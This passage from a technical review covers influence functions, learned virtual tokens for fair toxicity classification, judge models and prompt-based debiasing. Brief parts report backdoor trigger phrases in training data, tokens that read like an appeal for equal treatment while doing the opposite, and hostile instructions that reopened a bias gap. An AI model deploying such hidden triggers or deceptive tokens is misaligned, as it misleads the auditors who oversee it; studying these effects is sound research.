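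| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with median loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| LeNet, 44,000 parameters | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The smallest network has slightly fewer parameters than four trigger tokens, which looks encouraging, but the larger networks also have more layers, so the table can't separate the effects of parameter count and depth. None of these networks combines few parameters with twelve layers of attention, as trigger tokens do. Weight decay also matters. On a dataset of small colour photographs, ResNet-18 reached 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

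An exact Hessian doesn't guarantee accurate influence estimates. Basu and colleagues computed one for an iris flower classifier with a single hidden layer of five units. The rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay but only 0.51 without it. In a related test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The main advantage of having few token parameters is being able to invert the Hessian exactly, but this removes only one source of error.

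The estimates were also much better for the most influential training images than for those at the 30th percentile. This may help explain why Fair-IJ worked better when it dropped only the highest-scoring comments instead of every comment with a positive score.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but here the test was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that the cause of the fragility was still unclear, and re-examined the metrics and procedures behind such tests.

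### What the estimates approximate instead

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explained much of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining by dividing it into five parts. Two are errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse Hessian. The other three arise because retraining and the influence formula measure different quantities.

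One is the starting point. Retraining from random values can end at a different solution that fits the data equally well, while the formula describes a small move away from the present solution. (Basu and colleagues had compared the two ways of retraining and found similar results, so this difference may not always matter.)

Another is damping, the constant λ that makes the Hessian invertible. It has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters. In the earlier case with one parameter, *H* was 2 and the dropped example had a gradient of −0.5, so the step was −0.25. With λ = 2, the step is −0.5/(2 + 2), or −0.125. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty, so it would move the parameter further.

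The last is unfinished training. If the original run stopped early, a second run changes the model partly because it trains for longer, and not only because the example is missing.

In experiments on images, text and tabular data, these three differences caused most of the disagreement. The two real errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the model would change if it fitted one example less closely while its other predictions and its parameters stayed near their present values. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. Grosse and colleagues adopted the same interpretation for large language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, likewise treats influence as a response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction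 of retraining.

This defence helps some users more than others. The formula estimates roughly what a moderator needs to know to make a small correction that leaves the rest of the classifier alone. But an auditor who wants to know how the classifier would have behaved without certain comments in its training data is asking about retraining, and a good match with the proximal Bregman response function is little help.

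### Removing whole groups of examples

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets and tested the effect of removing each group on logistic regression models. Each group made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups contained similar examples. Others contained examples that all had high influence on the same test case, much like the comments that Fair-IJ selects.

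The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were much less accurate and usually too small. Koh and colleagues had expected worse results, and their theory doesn't fully explain the good ones. They construct counterexamples in which the pattern fails, so it must depend on properties of real datasets.

These results support using Fair-IJ on a linear head, which is a form of logistic regression when BERT is frozen. They provide much less evidence about tokens, whose loss is not convex.

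*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction for the underestimation. The standard formula divides by the curvature of the whole dataset, including the removed example's contribution. The rescaled version excludes that contribution. For logistic regression, this means dividing each example's predicted step by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example supplies.

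Researchers removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data in five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds. The rescaled influence estimates closely matched the results of retraining, while the standard estimates typically underestimated them. In another test, the researchers classified film reviews from embeddings of 512 numbers. The two methods agreed when there were many more reviews than parameters, but only the rescaled version stayed accurate as the number of reviews fell.

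The repair would make little difference for ten trigger tokens trained on CivilComments. In a linear model, the leverages add up to at most the number of parameters, so with 7,680 parameters and 269,038 comments, the average leverage would be at most 0.029. The average correction would then be about 3%. With only 450 labelled comments, as in one of the FairReprogram experiments, there would be 17 parameters per comment, and the correction could be large.

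The rescaled formula still sums the steps for individual examples, so it doesn't capture interactions between them. Suppose two identical comments each supply 20% of the curvature in a model with one parameter. The standard formula gives a step of 2 units for removing both, and the rescaled formula gives 2/0.8, or 2.5. The correct step for a quadratic loss is 2/0.6, or about 3.3, because removing both comments takes away 40% of the curvature. A set of comments selected for similar effects on the same gap may well contain near-duplicates.

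### Tests on large language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a largely negative answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and set three tasks:

- **Harmful data:** find the harmful examples in a mixed training set, given a harmful reply from the model.
- **Class attribution:** find training examples of the same class as a test example, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic problem.
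- **Backdoors:** find training examples that contain the same hidden trigger phrase as a test prompt.

The researchers compared three gradient-based methods with representation matching, which looks for training examples that produce similar internal activations. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama was of the expected kind.

| Task | Three gradient-based methods (%) | Representation matching (%) |
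|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0–99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, one trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6 | 100 |

The score of 0.1% on rare harmful examples is far below the 8% expected from random picks, so something systematically pushed harmless examples to the top. Large gradients are one possible cause. Some later studies divide each gradient by its length to prevent this, but Fair-IJ's formula does not.

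Most of these tasks, however, assume that the examples a person would consider relevant are the ones that influenced the model, instead of testing this by retraining. That assumption favors representation matching, which looks for resemblance. In a more direct check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on the examples that each method had selected. Representation matching again did better on emotions and grammar, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This check shows which examples are useful for training, but not the effect of removing them.

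Li and colleagues propose three causes for the poor results. The first is that the damped inverse Hessian of a very large model is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the method reduces to comparing gradients. This fits their finding that methods with and without a Hessian performed similarly. The problem applies less to ten tokens, because there are 35 times as many comments as parameters. But Fair-IJ's recurrence, as printed, may reintroduce it, because it also scores comments mostly by how their gradients align.

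The second cause is uncertain convergence, which also affects tokens. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the gradient-based methods was unstable, while representation matching stayed highly accurate.

The third argument is that influence functions measure changes in parameters rather than behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless or harmful examples moved its parameters by the same distance (0.13), but the success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.2 percentage points after the harmless examples and 90.7 after the harmful ones. This argument is weak because an influence score depends on the direction of a parameter change as well as its length, and two changes of equal length in different directions can have very different effects on behaviour.

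*Under the Influence*, from November 2026, is a better-controlled test of whether influence functions find relevant text. To establish whether a model learned a grammatical pattern from the sentences containing it, the researchers trained one GPT-2-type model on a corpus with those sentences and another on the same corpus without them. For words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation, removing the sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% in the model trained on the most text.

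They then looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence on each test sentence. For the easiest pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained the same pattern. The best figures were 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive words such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found perfectly.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts that connect two entities, such as a country and its capital, 66% of the top ten sentences in one experiment mentioned only one of the two, and 19% mentioned both. So the comments that Fair-IJ drops may not look biased to a moderator, even if the scores are accurate. However, the models were small, and the researchers used one seed.

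Deleting highly relevant examples may have little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to Fair-IJ's selection rule. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters by their influence on the tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then retrained each model after either deleting the top or bottom 2.5% of examples or doubling their weight, keeping the order of the training data fixed. Neither intervention reliably worked better than doing the same to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction.

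Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better than deleting those examples. The models declined unanswerable questions more often when the new answers declined the question, and less often when the new answers attempted a reply. Both effects were larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples, so the scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

The result was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, deleting examples from either end of the ranking changed the 7-billion-weight model's score from 0.792 to 0.784. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880 but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers also measured social bias with BBQ, a question-answering test. They chose the examples for their effect on refusal, though, so the small changes in the BBQ score are weak evidence of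 what a fairness edit would do.

Other evidence is more favourable to deletion. According to *Under the Influence*, the experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* covered 15 grammatical patterns, and removing the most influential sentences, which didn't contain the patterns themselves, lowered accuracy more than removing equally many random ones. Deletion can therefore change accuracy in the predicted direction when a model learns from a small corpus, but this doesn't carry over reliably to fine-tuning a larger pretrained model. Training trigger tokens falls somewhere between these two cases, because it involves few trainable parameters on top of a pretrained model.

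Which comments rank as most influential also depends partly on the scoring method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring training examples on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings agreed moderately between methods of the same kind, such as two based on gradients, but little between methods of different kinds. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly developed such methods separately from evaluating them, because exact tests require retraining.

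### Fairness and toxicity

*FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) uses influence scores to choose a new weight for each training example, then retrains the model with those weights. The weights are chosen to bring the predicted differences between groups in true positive and true negative rates toward zero on a validation set, with a penalty that keeps them close to their original values. As in Fair-IJ, only the validation examples need group labels.

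In one experiment, three small networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and the background colour represented the group. The researchers created three kinds of imbalance between colours or classes. Retraining narrowed the equalised odds gap in eight of the nine combinations of network and imbalance, and raised accuracy in all nine. The gap here is the mean of the two rate differences, whereas Fair-IJ uses their sum, which is twice as large.

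The improvements varied widely in size. When colour was strongly linked to the correct answer, the gap fell from 0.043 to 0.004 in one network but only from 0.065 to 0.053 in another. Four of the eight improvements were 0.001 or 0.002, and the published results do not include the spread between runs.

These gaps were measured on retrained models, so errors in the influence scores cannot make them look smaller than they are, which is an advantage over an edit based only on predictions. But the results are a weak test of the scores. The weights should have brought the predicted gap close to zero, and the real gap often stayed well above zero. Inaccurate scores, the penalty on the weights, and differences between validation and test data could all have contributed to this difference.

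*IF-GUIDE* began with a removal test that had poor results. The researchers trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used standard influence functions to rank the text by its effect on toxic output. Removing up to 10% of the training examples and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy on a language test by 13%.

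They then changed the method in three ways. They subtracted each text's influence on harmless output from its influence on toxic output, since ordinary words and punctuation can affect both. They scored single tokens instead of whole documents, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. They also trained the model to give the selected tokens a low probability instead of deleting them. With no more than 2% of the tokens selected, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic completion fell from 56% to 5%, while perplexity rose only from 25.8 to 26.8.

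Fair-IJ already does something like the subtraction, because the gradient of a gap is the difference between the gradients for two groups. The comparison is less controlled, since comments about Muslims differ from other comments in many ways besides how the classifier treats them. Scoring single tokens matters less for short comments with one label each. The penalty resembles the rewriting that Luo and colleagues tested. In both studies, changing what the model learned from the selected text worked much better than leaving the text out. For toxicity labels, the equivalent would be correcting the labels of the selected comments, as the Google study of ten virtual tokens did.

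In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used influence estimates to find wrong labels. They relabelled 20% of the nines in a set of handwritten fours and nines as fours, trained a small network, and scored each training image by how much it contributed to the network's mistakes on test images. A single threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled. On chest X-rays, mislabelled images also tended to have higher scores, even though the researchers used the Hessian of only the last layer.

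These experiments show that influence scores can find errors, but the researchers did not remove the images and retrain to test the predicted effect. The task was also easier than finding biased toxicity labels, because the researchers flipped labels at random and knew the correct labels of the test images. Biased annotators would probably mislabel the validation comments in the same way as the training comments, so the wrong training labels would appear helpful.

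### The missing test for virtual tokens

An exact inverse Hessian for the few thousand token parameters would remove one source of error in the influence estimates. Errors from unfinished training, non-linear layers and interactions between hundreds of removed comments would remain.

No published study appears to have removed the comments selected by an influence method, retrained only the virtual tokens and compared the result with the method's prediction. The Google study retrained ten tokens after correcting labels but measured only whether the classifier improved.

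The test would be affordable. A researcher could train the tokens on all the comments, select sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comments by their influence on the gap, and carry out four kinds of run:

| Training run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Continue with all comments | The effect of longer training alone |
| Continue without the selected comments | The actual effect near the present solution |
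| Continue without random comments that have the same labels and groups | Whether the influence scores add anything to the labels and groups |
| Start again without the selected comments | The classifier that would exist if nobody had collected them |

A continued run of 6% of the original training steps, as in Basu and colleagues' experiments, would take about an hour and a half at the IBM team's speed. Five seeds with all four set sizes would need 45 runs, or about 65 hours. Retraining from scratch once for each seed would add five days, bringing the whole test to about eight days on one A100 processor.

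The researcher should keep the data in the same order across runs, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, so that reshuffling doesn't hide the effect. The researcher should also compare predictions and error rates for each group rather than token values, which can differ between runs without affecting the output. BERT marks position by adding a vector to each input, and training can absorb that vector into a virtual token. Ten tokens can therefore swap roles without changing the output, so a new run may produce any of more than three million equivalent arrangements.

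A linear head would be a useful control because it is quick to retrain and Koh and colleagues' results suggest that the predicted ranking should be accurate. If the head passed the test and the tokens failed, the non-linear layers would be the likely cause.

Retraining may well narrow the gap much less than Fair-IJ's edit does, because the IBM team's search allowed only scales far above 1/*N*.

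## Tests of virtual tokens across seeds, datasets and models

Retraining virtual tokens with different seeds shows how much a result depends on chance, and testing them on new data, with new wording or in another model shows how well it generalises. The trigger-token experiments on text used only three to five seeds and one dataset. The most detailed recent test is of a related task, in which virtual tokens help a model recognise biased text.

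### Training a judge of biased replies

Janusko and colleagues adapted language models that act as judges, scoring another chatbot's replies. The replies come from FairBotBench, a set of conversations between shop chatbots and fictitious customers. Three people rated each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for bias, toxicity and personalisation (how well the reply suits the customer). The judge has to predict the rounded mean of the three ratings. Training used 9,615 replies and testing used 1,941.

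The researchers froze four models: two Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained a set of 32 virtual tokens for each model on each of the three qualities, 12 sets in all. The tokens go in front of a short written rubric and the exchange to be rated. For bias and personalisation, the input also includes the customer's profile.

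A better judge of bias can help a developer find biased replies or compare two chatbots, but the replies can become fairer only if the developer acts on the scores. The study measures agreement over all replies together, so it cannot show whether the judge is equally accurate for different groups of customers.

### Krippendorff's α and the broken baselines

The main measure of agreement is Krippendorff's α:

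$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

In its simplest form for numerical ratings, *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score for the same reply. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all the human and model scores combined. Perfect agreement gives 1. A value of 0 means two scores for the same reply differ as much as two random scores, and a negative value means they differ more.

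Suppose the human score is 2 for a quarter of the replies, 3 for half and 4 for the last quarter. In a large test set, five possible judges would get these results:

| Judge | *D<sub>o</sub>* | *D<sub>e</sub>* | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the humans every time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always one point too low | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Always answers 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always answers 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
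| Turns the scale upside down | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Janusko and colleagues use the ordinal version, in which the distance between two scores depends on how many ratings lie between them. With that version, the judge that always answers 1 gets −0.88 and the judge that always answers 3 still gets 0.

Tuned tokens beat the short rubric alone in all 12 combinations. The gains were particularly large for the smallest Qwen model, where α rose from −0.762 to 0.746 for bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 for toxicity. These baselines were so low because the untuned Qwen models mostly gave scores of 1 and 2 for both, while the human scores centre on 3 for bias and lie mostly at 4 and 5 for toxicity. A judge that always answered 3 would have an α of about 0 for bias, so about half of the gain of 1.5 could come from moving the scores to the correct part of the scale. The rest requires telling replies apart, and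 an α of 0.746 is good regardless of the baseline.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a different fault. It used the toxicity scale backwards, which partly explains its α of −0.539. Reversing its answers would have raised α to 0.391.

Most of the tuned judges also scored more than 94% of replies within one point of the human score. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a judge that always gave a bias score of 3 would be off by more than one point only when the human score was 1 or 5.

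The choice of starting values also inflates the results. The researchers tried starting the tokens from random numbers and from the embeddings of a written instruction, and their main comparison uses whichever did better on the test set. If two runs differ only by chance, the better one is on average 0.56 standard deviations above their common mean. For the larger Qwen model, where the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.015, this adds less than 0.01 to α. For the 1-billion-weight Llama model, where the standard deviation reached 0.09, it could add 0.05. Both amounts are far too small to explain the largest gains, but 0.05 could change the order of two similar judges.

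The tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge beat two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. The Qwen judge had been trained on thousands of human ratings, while the hosted models had only the short rubric. The comparison therefore shows the value of that training more than the models' relative ability.

### Untrained tokens and missing rubrics

Janusko and colleagues also put 32 random, untrained tokens in front of the rubric to separate the effect of training from the effect of inserting strange vectors. They repeated this with ten seeds and two vector lengths. The untrained tokens sometimes improved on a broken baseline, and the results varied widely, especially for toxicity on the larger Qwen model. The tokens take some attention away from the text, so they can stop a model from giving every reply the same score even though they teach it nothing about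 toxicity.

Trained tokens did better than untrained ones in every case except bias on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with random initialization, where training was unstable. A similar disturbance may explain why FairReprogram's triggers narrowed the gaps even without a fairness term.

In another test, the researchers trained and used the tokens without a written rubric. The larger Qwen model did slightly better, with gains in α of 0.042 for bias, 0.082 for personalisation and 0.028 for toxicity. The 8-billion-weight Llama model did worse on all three, and its α for toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. Qwen's small gains may come from a change in how the researchers read the answer. Without a rubric, they took the most probable of the five digits, whereas the other judges wrote their answers freely. Still, the tokens alone clearly gave Qwen most of the information it needed to rate the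 replies.

### Variation between seeds

Across three seeds, the gains from tuning persisted in most conditions, and the larger models were generally more stable. Other studies found much more variation when training data were scarce. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Apple trained one to three virtual tokens on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to find objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. They used ten example images per dataset. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 12% to 43% of the average score, depending on the dataset. Running the same trained tokens again changed the scores very little, so nearly all the variation came from training.

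With the first seed, the tokens beat the untouched model on all eight datasets where the model could do the task. Of the 16 runs with the other two seeds, six scored below the untouched model. Two of those six are on a dataset for which the study reports conflicting scores for the same tokens, so four is the safer count. The first seed alone would have made the method look dependable. Learned vectors can make a model's answers worse, so they need the same checks as any other change to a model.

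LoRA was more stable than the tokens on six of the eight datasets. The researchers calculate that the tokens' standard deviation was 7.9 times LoRA's on average. The median ratio is 3.6, but one dataset with a ratio of 37 greatly raises the average. On that dataset, LoRA was stable but scored poorly, averaging 5.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 9.3 for the untouched model and 13.5 for the tokens.

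The researchers attribute the tokens' instability largely to their small number of parameters, but a medical study suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss* (2026) adapted a frozen vision model to screen for mild cognitive impairment. The larger of two LoRA versions had the most variable accuracy of all the methods, while three learned tokens with 1,152 parameters identified patients best. The paper's explanation is that too many trainable parameters can make training unstable on a small dataset. The learning rate and starting values probably matter too, since *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists sensitivity to both among prompt tuning's main problems.

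An average over seeds can also hide changes in individual decisions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuned language models varied considerably across seeds, both in their overall scores and in their predictions for the same test item. A model could therefore have the same gap between groups with two sets of trigger tokens but flag different comments, which matters to the people who wrote them. The study also cites a 2022 review of 85 language-technology papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

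### Toxicity tokens on a second dataset

Janusko and colleagues tested their toxicity tokens, without further training, on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. These texts are isolated statements with no customer or shop. Before tuning, three of the four models had a negative α. The tokens raised α for all four, with the 9-billion-weight Qwen model scoring highest at 0.619. The 8-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.410, and the two small models scored lower.

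The tokens had thus learned something about toxicity beyond how often each score occurs in FairBotBench. But even the best judge was off by 0.9 points on average, and 22% of its scores were more than one point from the human score. The best tokens on the new data had started from the written instruction, whereas random starts had worked slightly better for the same model on FairBotBench, so a developer who chose the starting values on FairBotBench would have chosen the worse option for the new data. For bias and personalisation, the researchers found no second dataset with suitable ratings, so it is unknown whether the bias judge works outside online shops.

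### Steering tokens in vision-language models

Tokens that help a judge use a rating scale may not change which features of the input it relies on. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with images in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. VLMs are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. "Bias" in this study means a preference for one visual cue over another, unrelated to social groups.

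Each test image combines cues from different objects, such as a dog in the foreground and a clock in the background. The model must choose from 16 object names, and its choice shows which cue it followed. The researchers added 32 "steering tokens" to the image input of two frozen models and trained a separate set for each target cue. The loss rewards choosing the target object and penalises naming an object that isn't in the picture. The test images show 16 kinds of object that did not appear in training.

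The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the target cue before and after adding the tokens, leaving out answers that named an absent object.

| Target cue | Qwen3.5-9B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | 52.9 → 99.3 | 54.4 → 98.3 |
| Background | 47.1 → 97.3 | 45.6 → 96.9 |
| Coarse shapes | 55.8 → 99.3 | 60.4 → 98.8 |
| Fine detail | 44.2 → 87.4 | 39.6 → 98.7 |
| Written word instead of the object under it | 12.0 → 97.7 | 43.3 → 98.4 |
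| Green channel | 47.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 |
| Red channel | 32.6 → 44.7 | 30.0 → 29.4 |
| Blue channel | 20.3 → 29.7 | 14.7 → 17.0 |
| Frequency amplitudes | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.8 |

A few vectors can therefore almost completely change which feature a frozen model relies on, in either direction. If the same holds for text, tokens could improve fairness by making a toxicity classifier ignore the mention of a religion, or reduce it by making the classifier rely entirely on that mention.

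The failures fit the theory that virtual tokens mainly select among things the frozen model already computes. The last row concerns how strong the light-and-dark patterns in an image are, regardless of where they lie. When the researchers asked the models to describe such images, the models described only the other object, and no set of tokens changed that. The researchers suspect that the models fail on colour because their first processing step mixes the three colour channels together.

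With a weaker penalty on absent objects, the colour tokens for InternVL reached 90% to 93%, but 12% to 28% of the answers named something that was not in the picture. A score computed only on valid answers does not count these errors.

The tokens also still worked when the prompt wording changed. Gavrikov and colleagues trained them with one question, "Which option best describes the image?", and then tested nine other combinations of question and answer instruction. The share of answers that followed the target cue stayed within 5.6 percentage points of the original for Qwen and 6.7 for InternVL, where the largest drop was from 98.5% to 91.8%. However, all of these prompts were neutral and none told the model to look at something else, so this was a much weaker test than the hostile instructions that reopened a racial gap in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment. Gavrikov and colleagues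 also trained the tokens with only one seed.

### Moving tokens to another model

A moderation team that replaces its model may not be able to keep its virtual tokens. FairReprogram's triggers worked on a copy of BERT trained with another seed, but a different model has different embeddings, and its vectors may have a different length. For example, BERT tokens of 768 numbers each can't be used in a model whose token vectors have 4,096.

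*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* loaded tokens trained on Qwen3-VL-8B into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without retraining them, which was possible because both models use 4,096-dimensional embeddings. The newer model's average detection score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, while the same tokens scored 14.7 on their original model. The score rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and fell by an average of 3.1 on the other seven. This was an easy case for transfer because the two models belong to the same family. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) assumes that soft prompts do not normally transfer between models.

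Training new tokens on an unrelated model is more promising, but choosing the settings can be a problem. On Google's Gemma-4-12B, the Carnegie Mellon and Apple researchers chose the settings using a few images set aside from the ten examples. The chosen settings beat the untouched model by 11.0 points on those images, but by only 0.8 on the test set. On three of eight datasets, a gain on the set-aside images became a loss on the test set. The same could easily happen to someone who picks fairness tokens by their gap on a small validation set.

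### Reading learned tokens as words

It would be easier to trust virtual tokens if an auditor could read them. The obvious method is to look up the real word nearest to each vector. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained tokens on GPT-2 for five classification tasks and added a second term to the loss, which pulled the tokens towards the embeddings of an unrelated text:

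$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - E(\text{text})\|^2}{m}.$$

Here *P* is the block of *m* tokens, *E* looks up the embeddings of the chosen text, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the tokens toward that text. On most tasks, the words nearest to the tokens matched the chosen text almost perfectly, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less. The text could be a random sentence or the instructions for a different task. Someone could use the same method to make tokens that read like an appeal for equal treatment but have the opposite effect. Ordinary training has no such pull, so the experiment proves only that misleading tokens exist.

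*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) argues that tokens will be readable only if training explicitly rewards readability. FairReprogram's hard triggers are readable by design, but using them lowers accuracy.

Another approach is to ask the model what its tokens mean. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a frozen 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained the word's embedding to produce a certain kind of answer, such as a flattering or very short one. They then asked the model to explain the word, replaced the word with the explanation and measured how much the answers still changed. Across seven kinds of answer, the learned word produced 92% of the intended change on average. Long explanations produced 83%, and the first synonym the model offered produced 25%.

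Results for individual long explanations varied widely around the average. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the explanation produced only 32% of the intended change, compared with 103% for the word itself, so an auditor relying on the explanation would have missed most of the word's effect. Some synonyms worked for reasons people would not guess. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 43 sentences to 16. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

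How an auditor asks about the tokens also affects the answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) keeps the tokens in the position they had during training and asks the model to describe them, which gives more readable results than looking up the nearest words. In a small arithmetic experiment, the Carnegie Mellon and Apple researchers trained ten tokens to make a model add or multiply the numbers that followed. The model produced gibberish when asked about the tokens alone, but often named the right operation when asked about them together with some numbers. However, it most often misdescribed the tokens that made it add one-digit numbers with 96% accuracy, saying the task was to continue a sequence.

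The tokens may also contribute little to a useful description. In the detection experiments, the researchers had the model describe the objects in the training images with its tokens in place, then turned the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5, while one produced the same way without tokens scored 12.2. An auditor should therefore also generate a description without the tokens and compare the two. None of these studies tested tokens trained for fairness.

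### Small adaptations and spurious cues

A model can learn a shortcut even when it has few trainable parameters. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, used LoRA to fine-tune language models on data in which irrelevant text, such as a date, tended to appear with one label. The models learned to rely on that text instead of the content, even with the smallest adapters. Models with larger adapters relied on it more when the cue was slight and less when it was strong, so no single adapter size was safest.

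Sekhsaria and colleagues did not test virtual tokens, but the data used for trigger tokens contain a similar cue, because comments that mention Muslims are toxic more often than other comments. When tokens are trained only for accuracy, using the mention itself as a sign of toxicity can lower the loss, as long as the frozen model represents the mention.

*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) offers a partial remedy for learned prompts in models that handle images. A user names the suspected cue in words, the frozen model estimates which training images contain it, and training reweights the examples to make the cue less useful. This improved results for the groups the cue had disadvantaged, without requiring group labels for the images. The method can't correct for a cue the user hasn't thought of or the frozen model doesn't recognise.

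## Comparisons with written instructions and activation steering

A user who wants fairer decisions from a frozen model can also write an instruction or use activation steering, which changes the numbers that the model's layers pass to each other while it runs. In Cherepanova and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, virtual tokens (soft prompts) were less accurate than the best written instructions in six of eight comparisons. None of the main studies below compares steering with virtual tokens directly, so any comparison between them has to allow for different models, data and measures.

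### Biases that survive a written prompt

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's original bias remains when a written prompt gives the model a task. The study used four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and 3,160 sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to one of two occupations. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either occupation.

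A model's selection bias for an occupation is how much more often it picks that occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female. If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", its selection bias for carpenters is 30 points. The researchers measured this bias first from the model's probabilities for continuing plain text, then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Using the same measure for both avoids the mismatch that may have weakened the correlations in earlier studies of intrinsic and extrinsic bias.

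Across 40 occupations, the biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. With Llama 3 8B, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above even when the prompt included up to 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes.

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias across occupations stays similar, even if the bias shrinks. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. With Llama 3 70B, asking the question directly cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation was still 0.94.

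On questions about other groups, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socio-economic status. The figure for age, 0.98, comes from only two groups, old and not old, over five seeds, so it mostly shows that the difference between them kept the same direction.

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried to break the link with different prompts. Asking Llama 3 8B to avoid bias lowered its average bias only from 27.8% to 25.8%, and asking it to review its own answer raised the bias slightly. Two other strategies had much larger effects. One asks the question with neutral placeholders in place of the words that could trigger a stereotype, then asks again with the original words. The other puts reversed stereotypes before the question, such as a claim that all drummers are women.

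| Strategy | Average bias, Llama 3 8B (%) | Correlation, Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
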